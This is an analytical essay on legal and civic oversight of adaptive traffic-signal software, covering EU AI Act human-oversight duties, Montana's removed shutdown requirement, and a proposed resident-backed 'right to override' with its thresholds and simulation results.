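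The draft adds a condition that could exclude many cities. A traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or operator that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under a 2022 directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same AI system is not high-risk when any other body uses it. The EU's list of essential services also leaves out traffic management that isn't an essential part of a public body's general activity. A council that runs schools and parks as well as 900 signals might argue that this exclusion applies to it.

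A court could reject the condition, because Annex III refers to "critical digital infrastructure, road traffic", and on a natural reading "critical" describes only the digital infrastructure. If the condition stands, residents may be unable to find out whether the oversight rules apply to their street, because a critical entity doesn't have to disclose its status to the public or even to its software suppliers.

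### Tools that propose but don't act

Google's Green Light and Miovision's plan generator leave the decision to an engineer. They resemble the analytics platform in the Commission's draft, which provides insights but doesn't directly trigger changes. If that comparison holds, their providers have no duties under Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight.

The Commission's general rules seem to support the opposite conclusion. Under them, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but the Commission won't apply this exemption to a tool that makes a specific recommendation on a case. New timings for a named junction are a specific recommendation. So if an approval tool is a safety component, the engineer's approval doesn't exempt it. To keep the tool out of the high-risk category, its provider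 has to argue that it isn't a safety component because it can't change a signal by itself.

The European Commission's examples for electricity show how unclear this boundary is. *Critical Infrastructure*, its web page of examples, classifies AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if its purpose is to support decisions about critical functions, but not if its purpose is to let a human operator check the anomalies. An engineer could easily describe the same product either way.

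If approval tools do fall outside the category, a city that requires an engineer's approval would, perversely, have fewer legal guarantees about its software than a city that lets the software act alone. Article 14 addresses automation bias, particularly in systems that recommend decisions to people, but in traffic control those are the systems most likely to fall outside it.

Providers and deployers would still have one duty, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, because it applies to AI systems of every kind. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which used to require them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. They no longer have to guarantee any particular level. An afternoon's course might therefore satisfy the duty, even for an engineer who has to review 43 plans a day.

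The legal duties change if the city later removes the approval step and lets the tool change the signals directly. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply technical documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors have good reason to put that restriction in their contracts, so a city should check for it before signing.

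### Older software and systems already in use

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. SCOOT predicts queues from detector counts and chooses the signal timing change that improves the forecast, so it fits this definition fairly well.

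However, the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and engineers wrote every step SCOOT uses to compare its options. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also exclude some long-established optimisation methods and classical heuristics. But the Omnibus lists "search and optimisation" among the types of AI that certification bodies may assess, so an optimiser can be AI, though not every optimiser necessarily is.

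A simple vehicle-actuated signal is almost certainly not AI under the Act, while a model like Shanghai's, trained on thousands of examples, would be. SCOOT and SCATS are harder to classify. A vendor that has advertised its adaptive software as AI will find it awkward to tell a regulator that it isn't. If a city replaced SCOOT with a trained model that made the same decisions at the same speed, Article 14 might apply to the new system but not the old one.

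None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. By October they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest.

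Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are normally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Replacing the optimiser with a trained model would probably count as such a change, but raising a maximum green time probably wouldn't. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private company that runs the signals under contract might argue that this deadline doesn't apply to it.

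### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 also lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

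The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For signal software, this should mean that the vendor tells the city if the software doesn't count pedestrians, and that alarms cover bad performance as well as broken equipment. A provider would find it hard to defend, under this clause, the systems in the National Academies survey that didn't alert anyone when a detector failed.

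Human overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is weak, because the Delft experiment showed that awareness doesn't remove the bias. A paragraph in the manual might satisfy it, but drills with made-up errors would probably help more.

Operators must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A green time in seconds is easy to read, but the reason for it may be unclear. An operator who sees only the maximum greens won't notice the effect of SCATS's calibration factor, so the screen needs to show that effect too.

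Under the EU AI Act, operators must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An operator can't reverse a green light that drivers have already acted on, but can impose a different plan for the next cycle. The software needs an override for each junction or small group of junctions, because an operator can't reasonably turn off adaptive control for the whole city to deal with trouble at one junction.

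Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene, or to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For traffic signals, the safe state is one of the fallbacks that cities already have, such as a stored timetable. Dark signals and a long red light on every approach are not safe states.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but it doesn't require them to review each output. Despite the similar wording, the override clause therefore doesn't adopt the veto view, on which people control a system only if they have a real chance to stop each decision. The article's last paragraph supports this reading because it requires case-by-case intervention for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a street camera, but not for traffic control. It generally prohibits the deployer from acting on a match until at least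 two competent people have separately confirmed it.

A city could therefore probably comply through operating limits, monitoring, a local override and a tested fallback. The limits would count as measures that the provider builds in or leaves to the deployer. The word "effectively" is the weak point, because nothing in Article 14 expressly requires a provider to show that overseers catch mistakes in practice. Green wanted that evidence before a government agency adopts an algorithm. A future standard could require such a test, and the Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements themselves.

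### What the city has to do

Article 26 requires the city, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Anaheim would have struggled with this during its SCOOT trial because it was short of training and senior staff. Even a trained operator may lack the necessary authority if they need a manager's permission to leave adaptive control.

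The city must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This could help the residents of the care home, because software that never counts them has unrepresentative data about who uses the crossing. But if the stated purpose is to reduce vehicle delay, counting only vehicles may be enough. The provider writes the statement of purpose, so a city that cares about pedestrians should ask the provider to include them in it before buying the system.

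The city must monitor the system while it is running. If the city has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. It must also immediately report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Gridlock that clears by evening probably isn't irreversible, so the city might not have to report it unless someone was killed or seriously hurt.

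The city has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a crash, but finding a pattern that develops slowly would require keeping them for closer to five years, the period given in the South African signals manual.

The penalty for a city that ignores these requirements is also uncertain, because each member state decides whether and how far public bodies can be fined. A company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

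### What critical infrastructure is excused from

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most kinds of high-risk AI in Annex III. The body must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and how people can complain. The article exempts systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, "with the exception of systems listed under point 2". Both exceptions still stand, because the Omnibus changed only the paperwork for Article 27 and did not change Article 86.

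Losing the right to an explanation under Article 86 probably makes little practical difference, because the article concerns decisions about a particular person, such as the refusal of a benefit, while a red light applies to everyone in the queue.

The missing assessment matters more, because it covers questions that nobody asked about the crossing outside the care home. An official who had to list the groups affected by a 120-second cycle would have had to think about people who can't stand for long. The assessment would also have recorded who made the decision and when, which would help with the tracing condition.

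Much of the Act's EU database of high-risk systems is open to the public, but providers register critical infrastructure systems only at national level. Public authorities don't have to register their use of these systems in the EU database either. This is presumably for security, since a public list of the software that runs a country's power stations would interest attackers, but that reason is less convincing for software that controls pedestrian crossings.

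Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. But the authority checks compliance with the Act, and a traffic system that causes long waits at a crossing may still comply. The Act also leaves the question of who pays after a crash to national liability law.

For traffic signals, the EU AI Act mainly regulates equipment and staff. It can require that a competent person is able to intervene, but it doesn't require the city to justify which road users it keeps waiting.

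### How Montana dropped its shutdown duty

Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), mainly to establish a "right to compute", which limits the government's power to restrict the private use of computers. As introduced, the bill also required deployers of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

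Legislators removed that duty before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) still requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", taking account of a recognised framework. One framework it lists is "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

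| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the AI off | Disable its control and revert to human control within a reasonable time | No duty | People can halt it in a safe state |
| Working without it | A fallback, with a redundancy and mitigation plan | No duty | A backup is one accepted way to make the system robust |
| Testing | Review the risk policy every year, and test it | No duty | Test the system before it goes on the market |
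| Risk management | A policy that includes the fallback | A policy, written after deployment, with no deadline | A process that the provider keeps up to date |

The enacted section doesn't require the deployer to follow, share or update its policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. Because the policy comes after deployment, it can't influence the decision to deploy, and one written a year later would come too late for a failure in the first month.

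The Act allows restrictions on private computing only for a "compelling government interest", and the original bill gave the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as an example. The amendment also replaced that example with the development of a risk management policy. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so a Montana city could still try to impose a shutdown duty on a private operator, but the duty would now be harder to defend in court.

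Montana's law probably doesn't cover the state's own traffic lights. It takes its definition of a critical infrastructure facility from a trespass law, Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025). The definition lists 22 kinds of facility, including refineries, dams and prisons. It doesn't mention roads or traffic signals, probably because the list was written to keep intruders off industrial sites, whereas anyone may drive on a public road. The nearest entry covers ports, railways, trucking terminals and other freight facilities, which don't include road junctions.

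The duty also covers only AI, which Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) limits to systems based on machine learning. That probably excludes SCOOT and SCATS. The system must also make a "consequential decision", which the Act never defines, or be a substantial factor in one. The bill as introduced defined AI and a facility the same way, so even the original shutdown duty would probably not have applied to a city's signals.

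### Human control of a thousand junctions

If a shutdown duty did cover signals, a city with 1,000 junctions couldn't comply by having its operators choose every green light or by posting police at the junctions. One officer per junction would require 1,000 officers at once, and more for the next shift.

The only workable meaning of "human control" is that the signals follow decisions people made earlier, in practice a stored timetable, while operators handle the worst places by hand. A timetable involves no more minute-by-minute human decision-making than adaptive control does, but an engineer has seen every plan in it and can predict what it will do.

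What counts as a reasonable time depends on the equipment. If the control room can switch every junction to its timetable with one command, the change takes a few minutes. If crews have to visit the cabinets, 20 crews that each reach four junctions an hour need twelve and a half hours to cover 1,000 junctions. A legislature that wants the change made within minutes should put that limit in the law.

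The best argument for a shutdown requirement is that it makes the city keep a working alternative. Montgomery County began adding one only after its central computer crashed. A shutdown also works when nobody understands the fault, which is likely with a trained model. Shutdown is also cheap for traffic signals, because many roadside controllers already have a fallback for a lost connection. If a vendor hosts the AI elsewhere, the city can cut the connection.

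Shutting down adaptive control increases delay, though, and the increase depends on how well the city has maintained the fixed plans it falls back on. According to British government figures, delay under SCOOT adaptive control is 12% lower than under up-to-date fixed plans and 20% lower than under typical ones. Suppose 100,000 vehicles an hour use the network and each loses two minutes under adaptive control. Switching to up-to-date plans would add about 16 seconds per vehicle, or about 450 hours of delay for every hour the system is off. Switching to typical, older plans would add 30 seconds per vehicle, or about 830 hours. An operator who isn't sure that something is wrong will hesitate longer to switch to the older plans, so keeping the plans up to date makes operators more likely to use the stop button when it is needed.

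In other infrastructure, stopping can itself be dangerous. An operator who takes over a power grid at the wrong moment could black out a region. The original Montana bill allowed for this by requiring deployers to consider the disruption before a full shutdown. Opponents could also object that an emergency stop gives attackers another target. MultiState doesn't report why legislators removed the duty, but Zolnikov complained more generally that "fear-mongering" was driving AI regulation in most states and making it unfair to business.

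For traffic signals, the more serious objection is that a shutdown duty helps only after somebody notices a problem. The care home's residents could wait too long at the signal for years, even if the system had a working stop button. Pressing the button wouldn't help them if the stored timetable also had a 120-second cycle.

The annual test in the original bill might have been more useful than the switch. A city could run one district on its stored timetable through an ordinary weekday morning peak and measure the queues, including pedestrians waiting to cross. A test at dawn on a Sunday would be easier to arrange but less informative, because almost any timetable would pass.

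## A proposal to let city bodies suspend a signal algorithm

The operators can stop the system, but they don't know how long the care home's residents wait, and the residents can't stop it themselves. The EU's AI Act wouldn't change this, because it gives the power to stop a system to people the city appoints. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a "right to override" that city officials and a civic board could use, as well as operators. Mushkani, who studies urban planning at the Université de Montréal, applies the idea to power grids and building heating as well as traffic signals.

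Under this proposal, officials and board members would respond to patterns of harm, such as one group of people regularly waiting much longer than others over several weeks. Nobody would review individual green lights. The proposal shares Green's aim of making institutions responsible for oversight, but it adds a way to suspend a system after the city has adopted it.

### Three levels of override

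| Level | Who acts | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | A designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service falls outside adopted limits | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

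Any resident can request an override, but only an official or the board can order one at the two higher levels. Each override requires a public notice, a machine-readable log, and a report afterwards. A board hold also requires a plan to fix the problem.

The system then enters a fallback that engineers have already tested. For traffic signals, this is a set of fixed-time plans that give pedestrians a green in every cycle, even if no one presses the button. Buses get priority on chosen routes, and no pedestrian signal stays red for more than 60 seconds. At the care home, this would cut the average wait from 50 seconds to about 26, the same effect as the 70-second cycle cap considered earlier.

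### What sets off an override

Mushkani's software would monitor how unevenly harm falls on different groups, the predicted rate of hazards, the minutes per day when a group loses access, and the quality of service. An override would start when any of these crosses its threshold.

The illustrative threshold for hazards is one in 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months. Mushkani doesn't specify whether this applies to a junction or a whole network. If it applied to each junction, a city with 1,000 junctions could expect a hazard about every ten hours without reaching the threshold.

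Unevenness is measured by a disparity ratio:

D = (group's average harm ÷ group's average baseline) ÷ (others' average harm ÷ others' average baseline)

Suppose the baseline wait is 40 seconds, but people at one crossing wait 80 seconds and everyone else waits 50. The first group waits 2 times the baseline and everyone else waits 1.25 times the baseline, so the ratio between them is 1.6, well above Mushkani's illustrative threshold of 1.2.

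The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the city used past waits as the baseline, and people at the first crossing had always waited 70 seconds, the ratio would be about 0.9 and there would be no override, even if the crossing had been neglected for years. For electricity, a customer's demand is an obvious baseline, but waiting at a crossing has no equivalent, so somebody has to decide what a reasonable wait is.

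The ratio can also fall without anyone waiting less. If the others' wait rose from 50 seconds to 70, the ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.14, below the threshold. If a city doubled all waits by lengthening every cycle, a ratio of 1 would stay at 1. A city therefore also needs an absolute limit on waiting.

### The traffic simulation

Mushkani tested the override on a simulated four-by-four street grid with marked crossings and one bus corridor. All demand was synthetic. The baseline was an adaptive controller designed to move as much traffic as possible. The override took effect when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeded 60 seconds, or when buses became too irregular. This test did not use the 1.2 ratio as the trigger.

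| Measure | Adaptive control | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay, mean | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Vehicle delay, median | 44.4 s | 50.6 s |
| Pedestrian wait, mean | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| Pedestrian wait, median | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Bus headway deviation, mean | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |
| Bus headway deviation, median | 1.34 min | 0.86 min |
| Bus headway deviation, 95th percentile | 3.61 min | 1.66 min |

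Headway deviation is how far the gap between buses strays from its target.

On average, the changes cut each pedestrian's delay by 48.2 seconds and added 6.0 seconds to each vehicle's, so they reduce total delay where there are fewer than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. Outside the care home there are 60 vehicles per pedestrian, so the same changes would increase total delay there unless the city gave a second of pedestrian delay at least seven and a half times the weight of a second of vehicle delay.

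The baseline is unusually bad for pedestrians. If people arrive at random, half of them will wait more than 90 seconds only if the signal stays red for at least about three minutes, and Dublin's cycles are usually capped at 120 seconds. Even with the override, simulated pedestrians waited slightly longer on average than the care home's residents do on the 120-second cycle they object to.

The improved median wait of 55.9 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the fallback. If no pedestrian red lasts more than 60 seconds, at least half of the people who arrive at random should wait 30 seconds or less. Mushkani doesn't explain the difference, but the results may include time under adaptive control.

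In the care home example, the median wait on the long cycle is 50 seconds, so the simulation's 60-second trigger wouldn't have helped the residents. The disparity ratio might have helped, since it would be about 2.4 if the city used the 21-second average from the short cycle as the baseline and waits elsewhere hadn't changed.

The simulation compares two ways of running signals. It doesn't test whether a board would act, or whether a simple cap on the adaptive software would have worked as well as suspending it.

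### What the lemma proves

Mushkani also offers a short proof, Lemma 1, that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below a cap at every step of an override, the ratio for the whole period also stays at or below that cap.

The lemma applies only to fallbacks that enforce the cap directly. A power company could do this by sharing out cuts in proportion to demand. A fixed-time signal plan limits how long each red lasts, but it doesn't compare one group's waits with another's, so the lemma gives no guarantee for traffic.

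The proof also adds up the steps in a way that isn't always valid. In this invented example, the figures are total minutes of waiting:

| | Care home residents: actual / baseline | Everyone else: actual / baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 180 / 90 | 20 / 10 | 1.0 |
| Afternoon | 10 / 10 | 90 / 90 | 1.0 |
| Whole day | 190 / 100 | 110 / 100 | 1.7 |

Both groups wait twice as long as they should in the morning and as long as they should in the afternoon. But most residents go out in the morning, so over the whole day they do much worse than the other group. The lemma holds if the two groups' baselines stay in the same proportion all day, which is unlikely on a real street. A monitor that checks only one hour at a time could miss this kind of harm.

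Even a correct version of the lemma would protect only the designated group. In Mushkani's electricity simulation, the override cut the ratio for customers with medical or accessibility needs from 5.61 to 0.69, so other customers lost a share of their demand about 1.45 times as large as the protected group's. That may well be fair, because a power cut is worse for people who depend on medical equipment, but the city has to justify it on grounds other than the arithmetic.

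### Who decides, and when

In Mushkani's published algorithm, the software checks the monitors, chooses the level, records the evidence, notifies people and applies the fallback before it starts a timer and a review. No person deliberates before the signals change, so people exercise judgement when they set the thresholds, choose the groups and design the fallback.

This conflicts with the policy in the same paper, which requires an official's decision for a municipal pause and a board resolution for a hold. A city would have to choose whether the board or the software acts first. Residents would keep waiting until the board meets to vote, but letting the software act first means a faulty reading could suspend adaptive control. For example, a stuck push-button can make it look as if people are always waiting.

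The best argument for acting before a review is that people can take months to discuss a threshold but have only minutes to respond to a reading. An engineer who sets a maximum green time also makes the decision in advance. The override also expires, and the review can change the threshold. A reasonable compromise would be to let the software start a four-hour fallback in one district but require a person to extend it.

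That defence works only if people have seriously discussed the thresholds. Mushkani proposes a "deliberative audit" to do this. Before launch, engineers and community groups agree on which places need protection and work through scenarios on a map. The software then runs in shadow mode, calculating timings without controlling the lights. At the care home, a few weeks of this would have been enough to work out how long people would wait. Next, the participants rehearse an override around a table, and any dissent is recorded on the worksheet. A city official must approve the launch and publish the reasons. After an incident, a review looks for causes without assigning blame.

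Mushkani tried parts of this process with city staff and with organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing. These participants helped choose the monitors and fallbacks and tested the escalation rules in tabletop exercises. They supplied no operating data and didn't endorse any threshold. The figures of 1.2 and 60 seconds are therefore placeholders, and no city should copy them without doing this work itself.

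### When the fallback does harm

Adaptive control sometimes helps pedestrians. Near the ferry wharf at Manly, in Sydney, thermal cameras count the people waiting, and the signals give them longer or more frequent greens when a crowd arrives. According to the NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer*, 34% fewer people now step out on the flashing red signal. The number of pedestrians there can rise from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes, and a fixed-time plan would not adjust to the change. A 30-day hold across the whole city would remove this benefit to fix a crossing somewhere else.

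Drivers would lose time too. *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with data from Sydney junctions. At 168 of them, pedestrians would wait an estimated 39.8 seconds per crossing if everyone obeyed the signals, compared with 10.4 seconds per vehicle. Levinson calculated that aiming to serve pedestrians within 30 seconds of the first button press at 95 junctions would save pedestrians 440 hours, while vehicles would lose 886. With 1.2 people in each vehicle, the change is worthwhile only if a pedestrian's time counts for more than 2.42 times a vehicle occupant's.

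At 29 of the 95 junctions, however, both pedestrians and vehicles saved time. A city that assessed each junction separately could start with those 29 and spend longer debating the other 66. Engineers validate the scope of Mushkani's fallbacks in advance, so an override could cover a single corridor.

Capping the adaptive software's cycle length may be better still, because it keeps the software's other benefits. In January 2018, the state transport department cut the maximum cycle in central Sydney from 110 seconds to 90. Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often* reports that over three months, pedestrian waits fell by at least 18% at every measured site, and buses ran as fast as before or faster on most streets. Better Streets campaigns for walking and cycling, but the size of the reduction in waits is plausible. If pedestrians have ten seconds to start crossing in each cycle, the shorter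 cycle should cut their average wait by about 22%.

Another option is software that factors in pedestrians' interests itself. *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that accounts for pedestrian safety, vehicle safety and delay, though somebody still has to decide how much weight each gets.

Suspension is most useful when nobody knows which setting is causing the problem, or when the vendor or the department won't change it. It also gives the vendor and the department a deadline. But the paper doesn't specify whether the board can renew a suspension, or whether the old settings return on day 31 if the repair plan isn't ready.

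### Boards that are slow or captured

Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes how a civic board might work. The board would have 12 to 18 voting members, chosen mainly by sampling residents to reflect the city's diversity, and would meet four times a year. It would hold extra meetings in response to high-impact projects or clusters of complaints.

Four meetings a year are too few to deal with an urgent problem. If a city used its 72-hour pause and the board took three weeks to meet, the old timings would return for the 18 days before the meeting. But the residents have already been waiting too long for years, so a few weeks of careful discussion may be acceptable. *Slow-governance in smart cities* (Sanfilippo and Frischmann, 2023), a study of smart junctions in four American college towns, argues for deliberately slow governance of such technology. But slowness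 is easier to defend before a city buys a system than after the harm has begun.

A greater danger is that organised groups will capture the body. Drivers far outnumber pedestrians on the care home's road, and a motoring group or a shopkeepers' association will find it easier to attend every meeting than people who can't stand for long. Such groups could also use the override to suspend a plan that favours buses. Mushkani's thesis recommends term limits, conflict-of-interest rules, independent facilitators, and payment and childcare for members. Mushkani also acknowledges that members may tire, and that a city can complete all the paperwork without changing anything. No city has yet used the framework for a full cycle of buying, running, challenging and retiring a system.

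The thesis is less clear than the 2025 paper about the board's power. It mostly describes the board as recommending a pause, although one passage gives it authority to order one. The difference matters because advisory bodies already exist. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, residents objected in July 2026 that the city was planning a new signal at the wrong junction. The city's mobility commission responded by asking for more money for signals, according to Wheaton's *GR Mobile Commission asks for more money for new traffic signals* (2026). The commission could support the residents' case, but its request was not binding.

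Even a powerful city board may have no authority over the signals. In Sydney the state owns them, and Better Streets notes that the city council can't change how they operate. Mushkani's policy covers municipal and contractor-run systems, so a state-owned network would need a state law.

### What the public can already see

A resident who wants to request an override needs evidence. Western Australia publishes signal timings from its SCATS network and updates them every three months, using one full week of data, according to Main Roads WA's *TrafficMap Information Sheet Traffic Lights*. These updates are frequent enough to reveal a cycle that is always too long, but not to support a 72-hour pause. The Victorian Government's *Traffic Signal Volume Data 2021* (2025) contains vehicle counts for each lane at 15-minute intervals.

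New South Wales, where SCATS was developed, doesn't publish its signal timings. WalkSydney's *Why won’t Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* (2025) reproduces five months of correspondence in which the department refused three times to share the data. Residents have begun timing the signals themselves. About 200 people have contributed nearly 400 measurements to a public map, according to Micromobility Report's *Infrastructure News*.

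Open data wouldn't be enough for Mushkani's monitors, because signal controllers record the first press of the crossing button, not how many people are waiting. *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency* (Levinson, 2026) estimated that number from how soon someone pressed the button after the last crossing period ended. After calibration, the estimates were still off by 22% to 24% on average. If estimated waits at one crossing were 20% too high, a true ratio of 1.0 would appear as 1.2 and trigger an override.

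In Levinson's video data, people who crossed without waiting for the signal reduced total delay by about a third. A monitor that measured actual waits would therefore give a crossing a better score when people, such as the care home's residents, lost patience and crossed on red. The monitor should instead calculate how long people would wait if they all obeyed the signal, and count red-light crossings separately.

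Public registers of algorithms describe systems in words. In the Netherlands' national Algorithm Register, South Holland's entry, *(Intelligent) Traffic control installation (I-VRI)*, says that there is no "human in the loop" for the signals' decisions, which stay within criteria set by people. It gives the maximum green time as an example of such a criterion, but not its value. The only impact assessment it lists concerns data protection. Zeeland's entry, *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*, adds that staff monitor and adjust the results, and that the algorithm translates local and regional policy choices. Neither entry tells residents how long these policies make them wait.

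Dutch authorities also disagree about how to classify these systems. South Holland and Zeeland list theirs as high-risk AI. Another authority lists its intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI) under "impactful algorithms", while Brabant lists its iVRI under "other algorithms".

The City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory* includes software that gives buses priority at signals. In a questionnaire about the software, city staff admitted that neither operators nor residents would know directly if it made an error, though they might notice a bus waiting for a long time. Staff also wrote that inaccurate predictions could delay vehicles on side streets, but they didn't mention pedestrians. The entry covers two bus routes. In February 2026, the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan reported in *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* that the system had expanded to every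 route in the city.

South Holland's entry shows where to send a formal objection, information that most signal users don't get. Mushkani's thesis proposes going further by letting residents correct public information, challenge a particular output, challenge a use beyond the approved purpose, and demand a review of the whole system.

These routes work well only if someone answers the requests. In Long Beach, California, council members complained this year that getting information about street-safety requests had sometimes taken three years, according to the Long Beach Post's *Long Beach’s streets are too dangerous, solutions too slow, City Council says*. The city had received 220 requests for traffic-calming evaluations in three years, and at one point all four of its senior traffic engineering posts were vacant. Mushkani's paper limits an override to hours or days but sets no deadline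 for answering the resident who asked for it. The thesis says such routes should have time limits but doesn't specify any.
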